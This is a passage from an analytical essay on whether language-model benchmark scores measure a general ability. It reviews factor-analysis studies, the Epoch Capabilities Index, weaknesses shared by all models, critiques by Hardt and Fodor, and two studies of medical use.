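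Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), reviews three earlier studies of this kind and adds a much larger one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports another.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 34 language tasks | 33% |
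| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | Mostly MMLU subjects | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 | 7 benchmarks | about 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 reasoning and language tasks | 72% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | about 50% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because some are shares of the total variance and others are shares of only the variance that the tests have in common. Only Burnell and colleagues found three sizeable factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Their sample was small, though, and comprehension correlated with the other two factors.

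A claim of a single factor can also come partly from the method. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that one factor accounts for 99.8% of the variance the questions share. They used the formula

ω = (Σλ)² ÷ [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)],

where λ is how strongly a question reflects the factor. If all 428 questions had a λ of only 0.3, ω would already be about 98%, and the formula has no term for a second factor. Their comparison of subjects is more convincing. In the four subjects with enough questions, a model's estimated ability had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.87 with its ability on the whole set, although each subject is also part of that set.

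### Size, ability or effort?

Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. A common factor therefore doesn't show that a model can do everything, nor does it explain why the correlations exist.

Kearns suspected that the factor was largely a stand-in for size, since larger models do better at most tasks. To separate the two, Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities (with strength w) and abilities influence scores (with strength L), leaving room for error at both steps:

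ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = L × ability + error

Kearns also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores level off near 100% and near the rate expected from guessing. With both changes, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, whereas one factor had explained 72% before.

Kearns takes this as evidence that the single factor was a proxy for size. But the S-shaped curve without a term for size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have split the factor, and accounting for size added little. Kearns's model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error than principal components did (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 tasks.

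In the thesis, Kearns also calculated the average correlation between tasks, which was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts, the correlation was still 0.48. So if two models have the same number of parameters, the one that does better on one task still tends to do better on the others.

The essay on "Claudiness" offers two other explanations for the common factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

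A weaker second component separates models that are good at using software but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and its models did not become equally exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world because the second component was only borderline significant.

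Exam scores may predict performance on other tasks because both depend on a general ability, or because developers have worked on both. The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has worked on, where a high exam score would predict success only if the first explanation is right. A new and unusual benchmark could help to decide between the two, but outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

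### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI relies on the common factor to combine dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It uses the formula that Paquin and Jain applied to MMLU questions, but treats each benchmark as one question with its own difficulty and discrimination. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. The gaps are tolerable because two models that never took the same benchmark can be linked through other models that share benchmarks with them. Suppose two benchmarks each have a discrimination of 1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

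1. Model A scores 88% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is about 2.
2. Model A scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2.
3. Model B took only the harder benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is about 3.
4. Model B should therefore score about 95% on the easier benchmark.

Ho and colleagues then checked the index against long software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance. On the fitted line, GPT-4's capability corresponds to tasks of about 4 minutes and GPT-5's to tasks of about 3 hours.

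Single benchmarks usually predicted less well, explaining a median of 62% across the 18 that had enough data. But GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, explained 75%. This is perhaps the best result in favour of exams, since answering a chemistry question has little obvious connection with hours of programming.

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how hard tasks are from models' results alone, and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. On the Israeli chemistry test, by contrast, how hard a question was for students had almost no relation to how hard it was for chatbots. Both findings can be true, because a task that takes a day is harder for nearly everyone than one that takes a minute, while 22 questions from one school test differ much less.

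These correlations are inflated by comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns. If the models had varied only a quarter as much in capability, with errors of the same size around the fitted line, capability would have explained about 26% of the variance instead of 85%. The index is therefore much more useful for telling a 2025 model from a 2023 one than for choosing between current rivals. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* adds that the index and the time horizon both show progress speeding up in 2024, but that this could come from how people make benchmarks, in which case neither confirms the other.

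A single overall score can also mislead a buyer who needs a model for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on a version of the index for software engineering.

Epoch AI set models a harder test by giving them tasks that its own staff are paid to do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They were also the top two in Lee's comparison, so the index had correctly identified the best models. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two that by then led the index, and none met the standard for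 an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The tasks come from only one organisation, but the results show that a score can identify the best model without showing whether it is good enough to do the work.

### Weaknesses that all models share

Correlations across models have a more basic limit, because they depend entirely on differences between models. Here are invented scores for four models and one person, in per cent:

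| Test-taker | Exam | Software tasks | Decoding odd sentences | Counting in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 10 | 12 |
| Model C | 70 | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Model D | 80 | 60 | 10 | 16 |
| Person | 60 | 40 | 90 | 90 |

Across the four models, exam scores have a correlation of 1 with scores on software tasks. All four models have the same very low score on decoding odd sentences, so that column has no variance and its correlation with any other column is undefined. With that column removed, the first principal component explains 100% of the variance in the table.

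Scores on counting in pictures also have a correlation of 1 with exam scores, although the best model gets only 16% of the counting tasks right. Because correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are, a factor analysis would list counting as one more good measure of general ability.

The two weaknesses are visible only when the models are compared with the person. Model B and the person have the same exam score, but the person decodes nine times as many odd sentences. With the person included, the correlation between exam scores and decoding is about −0.2. McCoy and colleagues' argument is about weaknesses of this kind, so even a perfect correlation between exams and other tasks across models would not count against it.

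Similarly, in Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Humanity's Last Exam, all 29 models got 85 of the 513 questions wrong. The researchers had to drop those 85, because a question that every model fails can't help rank the models. Some of these questions may be extremely hard for people too, or have a wrong answer key, but they would be a good place to start looking for a weakness common to all models.

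The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried adding people to Epoch AI's index. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore uses four scales, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks), and legacy question answering. It predicted left-out scores far better than a single scale did.

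By late August 2026, the leading models ranked above every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, including committees of experts. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts, though in four of ten runs the models were still below the average person. These positions are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores were available and the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything.

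### Rankings, levels and Fodor's objection

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes three things a benchmark can get right: the order of the models, their level of performance, and the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Most of the evidence above concerns the order.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has a similar view of benchmarks in general, which he calls "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, explains why. When researchers retrained the best-known image recognition systems on a dataset designed to be as unlike the original as possible, the systems ranked in the same order. Their accuracy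 did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that benchmarks can show which model is better, but not how good it is.

He thinks even the rankings are less reliable for language models, for two reasons. First, a worse model may have seen more text that resembles the test, so he proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it. Second, people often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding other models can then change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and B wins the third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two weaker models that come between B and A on the third task and behind both on the others. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B moves ahead.

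*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that benchmark scores do not reliably indicate general ability in language models. Fodor's reasoning is that scores stop being a good measure when developers aim for high ones, much as coaching for an IQ test raises the result but makes it a worse predictor of other things. He cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the public physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. He also notes that few benchmarks come with evidence that models with high scores do well on real tasks.

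Fodor's second argument is that models often fail when a question changes slightly. On GPQA, experts' advantage over non-experts was twice as large on the hardest questions as on the easier ones, while models scored about the same on both. He suspects that models reach their answers differently from people, perhaps by using superficial shortcuts.

Fodor's first argument looks too strong given later results. If developers had only fitted their models to particular benchmarks, GPQA scores would hardly predict success at long software tasks. Fodor could reply that developers have worked on software too, as in the contingent world, and the correlations can't rule that out. The correlations don't affect his second argument, because they wouldn't reveal a weakness to slight changes in the questions if all models shared it. But much of his evidence comes from GPT-4 and earlier models, and some of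 these effects, such as that of reordering the answers, have since shrunk.

### Two studies in medicine

Models now make few mistakes on medical exams, including Spain's, so medicine is a good field for studying what exams miss. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

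When the models received the descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor trials in which language models played the patients predicted the participants' results.

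The conversations explain part of the loss. Participants left out important details, and when a model mentioned the right condition, participants did not always include it in their answer. A good doctor would have asked about the missing details, and the models' later training may not have taught them to do so. Next-token prediction is not an obvious cause, because the same models did well when they had the full description. No group of participants chatted with a doctor, so the study can't show how much of the loss a doctor would have prevented.

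*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a task closer to a doctor's work. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

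Here the system had to decide what to find out, whereas an exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that success in exams would extend to practical skills, but in this part of medicine it evidently has. The comparison on the hardest cases somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist, but the system still led by 33 points on ordinary emergencies.

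The two results are compatible. The Oxford participants had to work out what to tell the model, while MAI-DxO generated its own questions and got answers from a simulation. The Oxford study also used models from 2024. Neither study had a system question members of the public with real symptoms, who may misunderstand a question or forget when their pain began.
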